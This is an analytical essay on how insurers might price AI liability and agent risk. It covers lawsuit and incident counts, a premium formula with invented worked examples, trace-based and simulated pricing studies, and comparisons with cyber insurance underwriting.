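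The starting year, 2021, is also odd because few businesses used generative AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Thirty or more suits that year suggest a broad definition that includes older kinds of AI. American Banker's article on generative AI, for example, discusses six class actions from 2022 over Wells Fargo's mortgage software.

Other counts are much lower:

- AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), citing an analysis on the legal website JD Supra, gives 22 AI cases in federal district courts in 2024 and 94 in 2025.
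- J.S. Held (2026), a consulting firm, recorded 73 suits in the first half of 2026 and says this was 86% of its total for 2025, which must therefore have been about 85.

The sources agree more closely on the number of copyright suits. Testudo's 11.2% share of 700 suits is about 78, and Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* counts just over 70. The sources therefore differ mostly in which other suits they count, probably partly because Testudo includes state courts.

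The figure has also changed as people repeated it. Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) makes the period nine years longer.

The 978% increase is evidence that plaintiffs are filing many more suits that involve AI, and the federal count supports this. Insurers can allow for that trend when they price next year's policies, rather than assume the number of suits will stay the same. But they can't conclude from it that using AI has become riskier. If the number of companies using generative AI grew twentyfold over the same period, for example, the number of suits per company would have fallen by almost half.

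### Incident databases

Incident databases list harms involving AI, mostly from news reports, whether or not anyone sued. Underwriters can use them to learn about a kind of failure years before a court rules on it. Alan Gray's *AI as an Emerging Tort Risk* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. The number of lawsuits in Testudo's data grew by a similar 59% over the same year, although both increases may simply reflect wider use of AI.

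Testudo's figures imply about 150 lawsuits in 2024, or nearly two for every three incidents. This ratio doesn't measure how often a harm leads to a suit, because the lists of suits and incidents barely overlap. A patent suit has no corresponding incident, and reporters ignore almost all of the wrong answers that chatbots give.

Few entries include a sum of money. Journalists can report a chatbot's dangerous advice the same day, but the cost may depend on an undisclosed settlement years later. Companies have little reason to publish their losses, and some harms have no obvious price. EconoFact gives the examples of discrimination by hiring software and deepfakes that invade privacy. It also cites MIT's AI Risk Repository as a gauge of the range of risks, but an insurer can't learn from that range how often any of them causes a loss.

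When the size of a loss is known, the loss may be of a kind that Testudo doesn't cover. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when fraudsters used deepfakes of its executives on a video call. The fraudsters ran the AI and Arup was the victim, though AI Central describes the loss as a liability that arose from a company's own AI. Testudo's policy covers claims by third parties over a client's AI output, so the $25 million shouldn't be used to price it.

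## Turning an agent's test record into a premium

Court records can help an insurer estimate what a lawsuit costs, but not how often a particular company's AI agent will cause one. Trout and colleagues propose taking that frequency from tests until insurers have enough claims to use instead. Their pricing formula, which they call schematic, combines the test results with other facts about the agent:

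premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

### The terms of the formula

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What an incident costs | Past incidents, with or without AI, and red teaming for the upper end |
| Probability | The chance of an incident per unit of exposure | Performance evaluations |
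| Exposure | How much the company uses the agent | Usage data, such as the number of calls to the model |
| System specifications | An adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | Audits and the underwriter's questions |
| Sector | An adjustment for the industry | The underwriter's judgement |
| Accumulation loading | An extra charge for losses that hit many clients at once | Mostly judgement, since actuarial methods help least here |
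| Profit margin | The share of the premium the insurer keeps as profit | The insurer's choice |

The first three terms multiply to give the expected loss, so severity has to be an average. Red teaming, however, finds extreme losses. Suppose testers trick a refund agent into paying out $50,000, when its ordinary mistakes cost $40 each. The $50,000 figure could help the insurer choose a policy limit, but using it as the severity would make the premium 1,250 times too high. To include such a loss in the average, the insurer would need to know how often it happens.

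Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure exposure with usage data obtained directly from model vendors, much as some car insurers use devices that record how their customers drive. Exposure has to be measured in the same unit as the test's failure rate. If the rate is per conversation, the insurer needs a count of conversations, and the amount of text processed is a poor substitute if some conversations are ten times as long as others.

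The adjustment for system specifications could easily count the same safeguard twice. Trout and colleagues want discounts for good safeguards, and note that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security. But if the agent was tested with a filter on, its failure rate already reflects the filter. A further discount makes sense only for safeguards that the test didn't trigger, such as a cap on refunds that no test conversation reached. The sector adjustment has a similar problem if the insurer has already used a higher severity for banks than for shops.

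The formula also leaves out the insurer's expenses. If commissions, claims handling and other costs took 25% of the premium on top of a 20% profit margin, the premium would have to be about 45% higher than the formula gives.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A retailer's customer-service agent will handle 2 million conversations next year. Testers run 5,000 realistic conversations and find no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.06%, because an agent with a higher rate would get through 5,000 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. (A quick way to find this bound is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

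At a failure rate of 0.06%, the agent would fail in 1,200 conversations a year. If 1 failure in 100 leads to a $20,000 claim, the insurer would pay 12 claims, or $240,000. With a 20% profit margin and the other factors set to 1, the premium would be $240,000 ÷ 0.8, or $300,000.

A second retailer's agent fails 10 of its 5,000 tests. The best estimate of its failure rate is 0.2%, which means 4,000 failures, 40 claims and $800,000 in losses. The premium is $1 million.

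The comparison is too favorable to the second agent, because its premium is based on a best estimate while the first agent's is based on a pessimistic bound. With the same kind of bound, the second agent's premium would be about $1.7 million. Using best estimates for both wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because the best estimate for the first agent is zero failures, which would make its premium zero.

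An insurer can use the credibility formula to combine an agent's test record with what it knows about similar agents. Suppose it knows that similar agents fail in 0.1% of conversations, and gives this knowledge the same weight as 1,000 tests. The first agent's test record then has a weight of 5/6. The agent's estimated failure rate is about 0.017%, which gives a premium of roughly $83,000. The second agent's premium is about $917,000. So an insurer could reasonably charge the first retailer $83,000 or $300,000 on the same test record, depending on how cautious the insurer is.

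A much bigger uncertainty is the assumption that 1 failure in 100 leads to a claim, which no test measured:

| Failures that lead to a claim | Premium with no failures in 5,000 tests (upper bound) | Premium with ten failures in 5,000 tests (best estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $3 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $300,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 |

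Ten test failures instead of none raise the price by a factor of about three, while the rows of the table differ by a factor of 1,000. If the second retailer's customers rarely complain and only 1 failure in 1,000 leads to a claim, its agent is cheaper to insure than the first retailer's at 1 in 100.

The formula has no separate term for the share of failures that lead to a claim, so an underwriter has to include it in the probability. But the performance evaluations that should supply this probability measure only failures. The share also varies between businesses with the same failure rate. A customer who is told the wrong opening hours will hardly ever claim, but one who loses a $3,000 holiday because of a wrong cancellation date might.

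Insurers could use data from agents already in use to measure the share of failures that lead to claims. If it is 1 in 1,000, an insurer would need about 10,000 failures to see ten claims. At a failure rate of 0.2%, that takes 5 million conversations, which ten retailers of this size would have in three months. The claims would arrive later, and somebody would have to search the conversations for failures, including the ones no customer complained about.

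The result also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each test run twice, first on whether the agent completed its task and then for seven kinds of failure along the way. A run can pass the first check and still fail the second. For example, an agent may repeat a payment without checking whether the first attempt worked. This does no harm if the first attempt failed, but if it went through, the customer may pay twice. An insurer should count both cases, because the harmless one is a near miss with the same cause, but a simple pass rate can hide it. The paper measures "cost" by the effect on pass rates, so it doesn't show what either mistake would cost in money.

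### Attack success rates

Suppose testers also try to trick the first retailer's agent 5,000 times and succeed 250 times. An underwriter who put this 5% rate into the formula would expect 100,000 failures a year and charge $25 million. These figures would be correct only if every customer were an attacker as determined as the testers.

The insurer needs to know how many conversations will be attacks:

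| Conversations that are attacks | Attacks per year | Successful attacks at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.1 |

Red teaming can't supply the number of attacks for the first column, because the testers decide how many to make. The retailer's logs might supply it if its filters record suspicious messages, but the number could rise suddenly when someone posts a working attack online.

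Even the 5% may not apply to real attackers, since it is an average over the methods the testers chose. If all 250 successes came from one method that worked every time, an attacker who knew that method would always succeed and other attackers would fail. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

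A successful attack will probably also cost more than an ordinary mistake, because the attacker is looking for money or data. An insurer should therefore estimate attack losses separately, with their own frequency and severity, and add them to the losses from ordinary use. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests were mostly adversarial, so they could help estimate attack losses only if the insurer also knew how often people attack its customers' voice agents.

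### Pricing from agent traces

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University, tries to calculate a price from an agent's trace, the log of everything it did during a task. The researchers argue that an insurer should price each combination of customer, task and trace separately, because an action that is harmless in a test environment can be ruinous at a bank.

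Their method has four steps:

1. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It scores the action on how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. It then multiplies the weighted total by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads a file scores zero.
2. The trace score, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst actions. One dangerous action can therefore outweigh many safe ones.
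3. A formula converts R into a probability of failure: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)). A score of 0 gives 4.7%, and a score of 0.5 gives 50%.
4. The expected claim is this probability, multiplied by the average loss after the deductible and limit. The method reduces the result if the customer keeps part of the risk or if the log would make it hard to blame the agent.

In the paper's example, an agent repairs a company's date-handling code and then runs a migration (a bulk change to a live database) without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code repair scores 0.081, and the migration scores 0.621. These scores lead to a failure probability of 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

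The premium is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus a charge for bad outcomes equal to 0.3 times the average of the worst 5% of losses, plus $50 for administration. Insuring a single task therefore costs $12,324, while the paper puts the cost of having an engineer review such a task at $80, so the company should pay for the review.

The example also departs from the paper's definition of the "worst actions" as the worst fifth. That would be two of the ten actions, but the calculation uses only the migration. Using both lowers the failure probability to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

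### Real and assumed losses

The paper uses some real data, but none of its losses are insurance claims.

| Part of the study | Source |
|---|---|
| Traces in the larger test, 25,000 tasks | Simulated |
| Traces in the smaller test, 1,000 tasks | Real agent runs from SWE-smith, a collection made up mostly of coding work |
| Customers | Four invented profiles, with average assets at stake from $2,000 to $250,000 |
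| Chance of a loss | Benchmark failure rates in the simulation, and the trace formula for real runs |
| Cost of a loss | Assumed, with 31 public incidents as a check on the scale |
| Effect of a human review | Assumed |

The researchers compared their method with simpler ones, including a flat premium for everyone who uses the same product and a premium based on the type of customer and task. In the simulated portfolio, the flat premium differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the full method.

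This result is much weaker than it looks. The simulator gave each task a hidden failure probability, then generated the agent's action scores from that probability with a little random noise. The target premium was the hidden probability multiplied by an average loss. The method did well largely because the traces contained scores generated from that same probability.

The paper also finds that under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers underpay by up to $55,000. An insurer wouldn't need traces to find this out. Multiplying the failure rates and average losses in the paper's own assumptions gives almost the same figures:

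| Type of task | Assumed chance of failure | Assumed average loss | Expected loss | Compared with a flat price of $19,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,200 | Underpays by $55,200 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 | Overpays by $17,000 |
| Web and support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 | Overpays by $18,600 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $300 | Overpays by $19,600 |

An underwriter could remove most of this unfairness just by asking what the agent does. Traces help find differences between customers who do the same kind of work, so the premium by customer and task is a much fairer comparison than the flat premium.

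The simulation behind the first row treats every failed task as a loss, leaving out the share of failures that lead to a claim. On that assumption, a bank whose agent did 1,000 financial tasks would expect to lose $75 million, and no bank would use such an agent. If 1 failure in 100 caused a loss, the expected loss per financial task would be about $750.

Using the 1,000 real traces, the researchers set the price from three of the customer profiles and tested it on the fourth. The average error was 69% to 99.6% lower than with a flat premium. But this doesn't settle whether the method works, because the "true" losses were calculated by the paper's own rules from the same traces that the method used to set the price. The smallest improvement was for the financial profile, which had only 41 tasks, most of them probably coding work too.

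The researchers also compared trace scores with whether coding agents actually completed their tasks. On 5,000 SWE-smith runs, their model had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it would give a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small neural network that used only the sequence of tools reached 0.676. The researchers prefer their model because a customer or claims adjuster can check its reasoning, which is a fair argument for a contract that people may have to defend in court. Still, 0.637 is a weak signal. In the simulation, the estimated and true failure probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, so the simulated traces were probably far more informative than real ones.

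The paper reports an AUC of only 0.548 for R alone. The formula that turns R into a probability keeps the runs in the same order, so it can't improve the AUC. The better figure must therefore depend on information beyond R, but the pricing formula in the worked example uses only R. In a small trial with customer-service agents, the relationship reversed because some agents failed by doing too little. An insurer would have to refit the formula for each kind of work.

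Other checks support the paper's categories more than its prices. An expert reviewed 300 proposed labels for real traces and accepted 295 unchanged, but had no actual losses to compare them with. The researchers found that 10,036 of 10,037 publicly recorded cyber incidents fit at least one of their types of loss. They say neither check establishes how often agents cause losses or what those losses cost. They present the results as evidence about which policies work better than others, not as final insurance rates.

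The most useful result may be about prevention. On the 1,000 real traces, the researchers simulated a human review whenever it would save more in expected claims than it cost. These reviews covered 18.8% of tasks and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to $3,069. Reviewing every task that used a dangerous type of tool covered more tasks (25.7%) but left that average higher, at $5,018. The dollar figures depend on assumptions about losses and about how much a review prevents, but targeted reviews plausibly work better than a blanket rule.

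Better pricing alone didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. The database example set the charge for bad outcomes at 0.3 times the average of the worst losses. At that level, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of simulated periods, assuming the insurer had no other capital. Raising the charge to the full average increased this to 79.8%. But in a related test, the same increase reduced the share of tasks worth the cost of insuring from 78.7% to 51.5%.

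The researchers also derive how much past data this kind of pricing needs. The required number of tasks grows with the number of features that describe a trace, and it quadruples if traces explain half as much of the variation in losses. An agent with one job and limited permissions needs few features, while a general-purpose agent may need so many that its history never predicts losses reliably. The proof assumes that past tasks are independent and resemble future ones, and an update to the underlying model could break both assumptions.

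### A simulated insurance market

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (August 2026), Yuan, Wei and colleagues studied whether more firms would use AI if they could insure it. They simulated 300 firms over 300 days, three times with insurance and three times without. A language model made the firms' decisions about buying AI and insurance.

The simulation includes real agent behaviour. An AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as drafting emails and cleaning up files, in a closed test environment, and a program checked its work for failures and broken rules. The researchers converted these results into sums of money using numbers they chose themselves. They multiplied losses by a general factor of 3.35 and by as much as 13 for the worst failures. They also gave each of four fictional vendors a risk multiplier, from 0.62 to 1.10.

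With insurance, 84.4% of firms were using AI at the end of the runs, compared with 75.0% without insurance. Four firms went bankrupt across the three insured runs and 13 across the uninsured ones. Insurers collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims, a loss ratio of 60%.

The adoption result is plausible, although the gap varied from about 6 to 13 percentage points between runs. A real insurer can learn almost nothing from the loss ratio, because the researchers set the size of the losses and the rules for premiums. They also held constant moral hazard and adverse selection, two of the main ways a real insurer could lose money.

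### From test scores to claims

In September 2026, Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant and former chief operating officer of a cyber MGA, wrote that underwriters need AI test results that correlate with how often losses occur, correspond to an expected cost, and work in a model of a whole portfolio. He hadn't seen anyone demonstrate this publicly, he wrote in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re made a similar criticism in June, saying that current evaluation methods are unfit for underwriting because they weren't designed for it, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

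Neither the trace paper nor the simulated market contradicts Proeve, since both assume the step from failure to loss. Later research doesn't seem to have answered him either. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, also from September, counts failures but doesn't measure the financial losses they cause. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), from the same month, presents a theoretical model of insurance for firms that keep people able to take over when AI fails. Its 25% chance of AI failure is a scenario value, not an estimate from claims data.

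Proeve suggests that policyholders and insurers both have reasons not to collect the evidence. Policyholders worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers worry about being held responsible for what they find. If a cyber insurer scans a client's network, discovers a weakness and does nothing, the client may blame the insurer for the resulting loss. The same could happen to an AI insurer that reads a client's traces. Proeve proposes that an independent organisation hold the data and rate the systems, much as a credit rating agency rates borrowers. This might solve the access problem, but the organisation would still need insurance claims to check its ratings against.

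An insurer would need years to collect enough claims to show whether test scores predict them. According to Proeve, Armilla's underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Suppose an insurer covered 500 tested systems, and each year 2% of those in the better-scoring half led to a claim, compared with 4% in the other half. The insurer would expect five claims from the first half and ten from the second. Even if scores were unrelated to claims, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one year in four. After four years, with 20 claims against 40, the evidence that scores predict claims would be fairly convincing, but by then the testers would probably be using different tests.

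Insurers could use customer complaints to check sooner whether test scores predict claims, because complaints are more common than claims and arrive within days. If agents with worse test scores don't receive more complaints per million conversations, an insurer has little reason to think they will lead to more claims.

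## Cyber insurance: whether security assessments predicted losses

Cyber insurers have spent almost thirty years assessing a technology that keeps changing, and unlike AI insurers they have thousands of claims to compare with their assessments. In 1997 AIG began selling cover for internet commerce, with premiums starting at $2,500 a year and a 25% discount for companies with a National Computer Security Association certificate, according to getAbstract's summary of a book on the industry. AIG had little claims data, so the size of the discount must have been largely a guess.

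### From questionnaires to scans

The market grew after 2002, when California passed the first American law that made companies disclose thefts of personal data. People who learned of a breach could then sue, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*. (Schwarcz is a law professor and Wolff a professor of cybersecurity policy.)

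Insurers assessed applicants mainly through long questionnaires about whether they encrypted their data, installed software updates promptly and used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Good answers didn't necessarily bring a lower price. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, collected more than 180 insurers' filings from 2007 to 2017, including 44 questionnaires and 96 rate schedules, the formulas that insurers use to calculate premiums. According to their findings, quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated schedules took account of security controls.

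The answers were also unreliable. Proeve, the former cyber insurance executive, wrote in Insurance Thought Leadership that about half the applicants who claimed to have MFA hadn't set it up properly, though this is his recollection rather than a study result. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may use MFA for its staff but forget a few old accounts. It could then answer "yes" in good faith even though an attacker could get in through any one of those accounts.

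Insurers could deter deliberate lies by checking a firm's answers after an incident. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this strategy with prices from Californian filings. As an invented example, suppose a firm saves $1,000 a year by falsely claiming a control, and has a 2% chance per year of a $500,000 loss. If the insurer audits one incident in ten and refuses to pay when the control is missing, the lie costs the firm an average of 2% × 10% × $500,000, or $1,000 a year. At any higher audit rate, the lie costs more than it saves. With 1,000 such clients, the insurer would see about 20 incidents a year and need to audit only two or three. But audits don't deter a firm that believes its own wrong answer, and they come too late to correct the premium.

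Insurers' poor information hurt them when ransomware attacks surged around 2020. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. Insurers hadn't anticipated the wave of claims, and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) puts American cyber premiums at $4.6 billion in 2021, more than twice the 2019 figure. Much of that increase probably came from higher prices rather than additional cover.

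According to Proeve, insurers began verifying what applicants told them only because of these losses. Many now scan an applicant's network from the internet for open connections, expired security certificates and signs of infection. Trout and colleagues report that such a scan takes minutes, which makes small policies profitable, although large clients still get a more thorough human assessment. Some insurers keep scanning during the policy and alert clients to new weaknesses. These insurers also get information on clients' security settings from cloud providers, which can show what an outside scan would miss.

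### Ratings, controls and later claims

Scans are useful for pricing only if firms with bad results have more claims. Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, tested this in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security from outside, supplied ratings for 365,000 organisations. Marsh McLennan matched them to 12,000 of its own cyber insurance clients, giving almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021. It counted the malicious attacks that clients had reported to their insurers and found a rate of 2.35% a year, or about 375 incidents in all.

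| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the best-rated firms |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

This is much better evidence than anyone has for AI tests, because the ratings came before the incidents and the incidents were real. Underwriters still can't tell from the ratings which firms an attacker will hit. If 1.5% of the best-rated firms had an incident each year, 7.2% of the worst-rated would, so about 93% of the worst-rated firms would have none. But the ratings are useful for setting premiums, because a premium depends on the average risk across a group of firms.

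It is less clear how much the rating adds to what insurers already know. The study describes no adjustment for a company's size or industry. Large companies have more computers exposed to the internet, which could give them both lower ratings and more incidents, and insurers already charge them more because of their revenue. Comparing well-rated and badly rated companies of the same size would be more useful. The study also counts incidents without measuring their cost, so it is evidence only about how often they happen.

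The paper doesn't state who paid for the work. Bitsight says Marsh McLennan chose the method independently, and Bitsight had no access to the claims data. But both companies benefit from the result, since Bitsight sells ratings to insurers and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice.

Bitsight's overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor, behind four of its own components, because it gave those components too little weight. The best predictor was patching cadence, which measures how quickly a company fixes known flaws in its software. A composite score for AI agents, like the fire-style schedule that Trout and colleagues want, would probably also need its weights corrected using claims data. An insurer with 500 AI systems and 15 claims a year, as in the earlier example, would take 25 years to collect 375 claims.

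Marsh McLennan has also compared claims with clients' answers to its own questionnaire, which has hundreds of questions. Marsh McLennan (2023) reports that firms using automated hardening, meaning software that applies secure settings to servers and other systems, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. That difference is too large to be the effect of hardening alone. Firms that automate hardening probably have competent security teams that do many other things well. An insurer can still use the answer to set prices, because it identifies lower-risk clients whatever the cause. But if an insurer required automated hardening, a careless firm that bought the software to qualify for cover might get little of the benefit.

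Later results suggest that questionnaires should ask how thoroughly a company uses a control. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood* reports that each additional 25% of a company's computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches for signs of an attack, was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm with EDR on every computer would be about a third less likely to have a breach than one without it. Firms whose MFA could resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker MFA. Yes-or-no questions about EDR and MFA would miss these differences. Asking whether an AI agent has "human oversight" would have the same problem, because a company could say yes whether its reviewer reads every doubtful answer or approves 500 an hour.

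### Loss ratios by quartile

If assessments work, insurers that assess clients well should pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims (a lower loss ratio). Trout and colleagues compare the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024, using data from state regulators. For each year, they average the loss ratios in the lowest and highest quartiles. The averages marked on their chart range from 16% in the lowest quartile to 101% in the highest. The gap was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware losses rose, and it narrowed after insurers raised their premiums.

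They also report that the best quarter's loss ratio was 29% below the market's on average. They don't specify whether this means percent or percentage points. If the market's ratio was 45%, the best quarter's would be 32% on the first reading and 16% on the second.

Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing can't explain such differences, so careful selection of clients, required controls and security advice must also have an effect. They may be right, but the gap is weak evidence, because sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and worst. Suppose 20 identical insurers each expect 50 claims a year and a loss ratio of 45%, and the standard deviation of a claim's cost is twice its average. The loss ratios of the five best and the five worst would usually differ by about 30 percentage points through luck alone. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers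 did best every year. The blueprint does mention two specialists with low loss ratios, Beazley and Corvus, but its chart doesn't track individual insurers.

A loss ratio also depends on the premium. An insurer with $5 million of claims has a ratio of 50% if it charged $10 million and 33% if it charged $15 million, even though its clients' losses were the same. The wider gap in 2020 could also have arisen without better underwriting. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40% while premiums stayed the same, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74.

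Even a real difference in claims could come from selection. Suppose one insurer uses scans to turn away badly protected firms, which then buy cover from a competitor. The first insurer's losses fall and the competitor's rise, but the number of successful attacks stays the same. The scans would be useful for underwriting because they predict losses, but they would not have made companies safer.

A German survey that Trout and colleagues cite comes closer to testing prevention. Over four years, cyber losses rose by around 70% among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. Again, selection could explain part of the difference, because insurers that tighten their requirements after a bad year drop their worst clients, which makes the remaining insured businesses look better as a group.

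### Will insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will do little to make AI safer. They argue that insurers lack data on AI failures because companies hide most of them, as they hid most cyberattacks, and that past failures are a poor guide to systems that keep changing. Insurers also lack the experts to inspect a complicated AI system, and an insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection would lose clients to competitors with a shorter application form. No one knows which safeguards work best, either. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to set premiums by revenue and industry, which may keep insurers solvent but won't lower the premium of a company that spends money on safety. They also expect insurers to cap or exclude coverage for failures that could hit many clients at once.

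Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers sometimes reduce a client's liability instead of the harm. After a cyberattack, the insurer usually supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Those lawyers may not want a record of which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use it in court, so even the insurer's claims files don't always show which safeguards the client had. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make companies report AI incidents and safeguards, but they expect insurers to manage some narrower risks, such as driverless car crashes.

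The Bitsight study weakens one of their premises, since a cheap outside measurement separated riskier firms from safer ones. But the discounts support their conclusion. The largest discount Trout and colleagues cite for good security is 25%, the same as AIG's in 1997. By Marsh McLennan's figures, a firm that moved from the worst rating band to the best would have about 79% fewer incidents. If its premium fell by only 25%, the insurer would keep most of the benefit. The firm would still gain from having fewer attacks, especially since insurance seldom covers the whole loss.

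Trout (2026) replies to them directly in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for AIUC, which would benefit if policymakers accepted his view. He says he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC didn't fund it. According to his longer paper, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded it.

Trout mainly argues that insurers can require precautions they can't price. An insurer that doesn't know whether MFA cuts losses by 10% or 40% can still refuse to cover a company without it, and cyber insurers now largely agree on requiring MFA and EDR. He also thinks crude premiums do some good. If premiums rise with how widely a company deploys AI, the company has a reason to hold back where the benefit is small. As for missing data, he argues that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, and that insurers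 already know what a copyright suit costs.

A requirement works only if the insurer picks a useful precaution and can check that the company has taken it. Some AI safeguards, such as a cap on refunds, easily meet this standard, but a rule that the company must "prevent hallucinations" is much harder to enforce.

Insurers must also be able to insist on security measures. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (MFA) standard. Trout and colleagues argue instead that competition for clients weakened underwriters before the ransomware surge, and that earlier minimum requirements might have spread MFA in time to soften it. Their account fits Schwarcz and Wolff's view of how competition affects assessments. It also suggests that AI insurers won't demand much until they have suffered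 some large losses, because AI cover is a new product that several start-ups are competing to sell.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the conditions under which insurance reduces harm overall. Companies must be too careless without insurance, and the insurer's efforts must more than make up for the moral hazard. Companies may be too careless because they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause, are racing competitors, or have overconfident managers. Whether an insurer corrects this depends on the kind of client, risk and insurer involved, and on how the insurance market works.

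Given these conditions, Trout expects much less benefit for small losses and for products that harm a company's own customers, because customers already punish a bad product by leaving. Most AI policies now on sale cover losses of this kind, such as those from a retailer's chatbot that gives wrong answers. By Trout's reasoning, insuring that chatbot won't make it much safer. He sees the most potential in insuring frontier developers against catastrophes that harm outsiders, with nuclear power as his precedent, but he thinks governments would have to intervene even there.

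The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Trout accepts that lawyers sometimes suppress the findings of cyber investigations, and he proposes transparency laws and clearer liability as the remedy. Both sides welcome California's 2025 law that makes large AI developers report their safeguards. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about liability and catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude or limit coverage of catastrophic risks, while Trout wants a specialised insurer that would have to cover them.

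### What a scan can't see in an AI agent

An outside scan works for cyber risk because the insurer can see the same exposed systems as an attacker. A scan shows much less about an AI agent. Proeve points out that a public chatbot might reveal how well it resists manipulation, but not which data it can reach, what it is allowed to do without approval or what happens after a wrong decision. From the outside, a bank's chatbot that can only list fees may look the same as one that can transfer money.

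Model vendors could supply some of the missing information, as cloud providers do for cyber insurers. Trout and colleagues list what vendors' records might show, including the model version, whether the client has turned off content filters, which tools the agent uses and how often a person has to approve an action. These records would be much better than a questionnaire, but they show what an agent has done, which may be less than it can do. For example, they may not show that an agent has permission to delete a database if it has never done so, and they would not show a spending cap that no request has reached. The insurer would still need to inspect the agent's permissions, with the client's consent.

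Insurers may not want to find every weakness they could, because finding one and doing nothing about it creates legal risk. Cyber insurers already worry about this, and Proeve thinks AI makes it worse because the faults are harder to define and there is "no patch to deploy". An insurer can tell a client to update outdated software found in a scan, but if a test finds that a chatbot invents a fee in 0.4% of its answers, the client may be unable to get the rate to zero. The insurer could write an expected error rate into the policy, as Munich Re does, so that both sides have acknowledged the fault and priced it. This is harder for a weakness that might let an attacker steal every customer's records.

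The comparison with cyber insurance may be too pessimistic in one respect. Ransomware losses were hard to predict largely because criminals changed their methods, whereas many AI losses involve no attacker. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this could in theory make AI losses easier to predict, but they expect the pace of change in AI to offset this advantage except in narrow uses.

That pace also affects what insurers should measure. A company's slow patching habits probably won't change much in a year, so a rating from January can still be informative in November. An agent's failure rate applies only to the version tested, which the company may replace in March. The closest AI equivalent of patching cadence would be the time a company takes to fix the faults that testers find. AIUC-1 already requires reports on hallucination tests to record improvements and deadlines, so insurers could start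 collecting those times now and compare them with claims later.

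## Comparing vendors, and insuring many clients of the same model

An outside scan reveals little about an AI agent, but the company that uses the agent can usually tell an insurer which vendor's model it runs on. Car insurers charge more for some makes than others because they have years of claims data for each make. AI insurers have no such data, but evaluators publish test scores for the major models, and an underwriter might use these scores to offer a discount to clients that use the best-scoring model. Two results from 2026 show that such a discount could easily go to the wrong clients.

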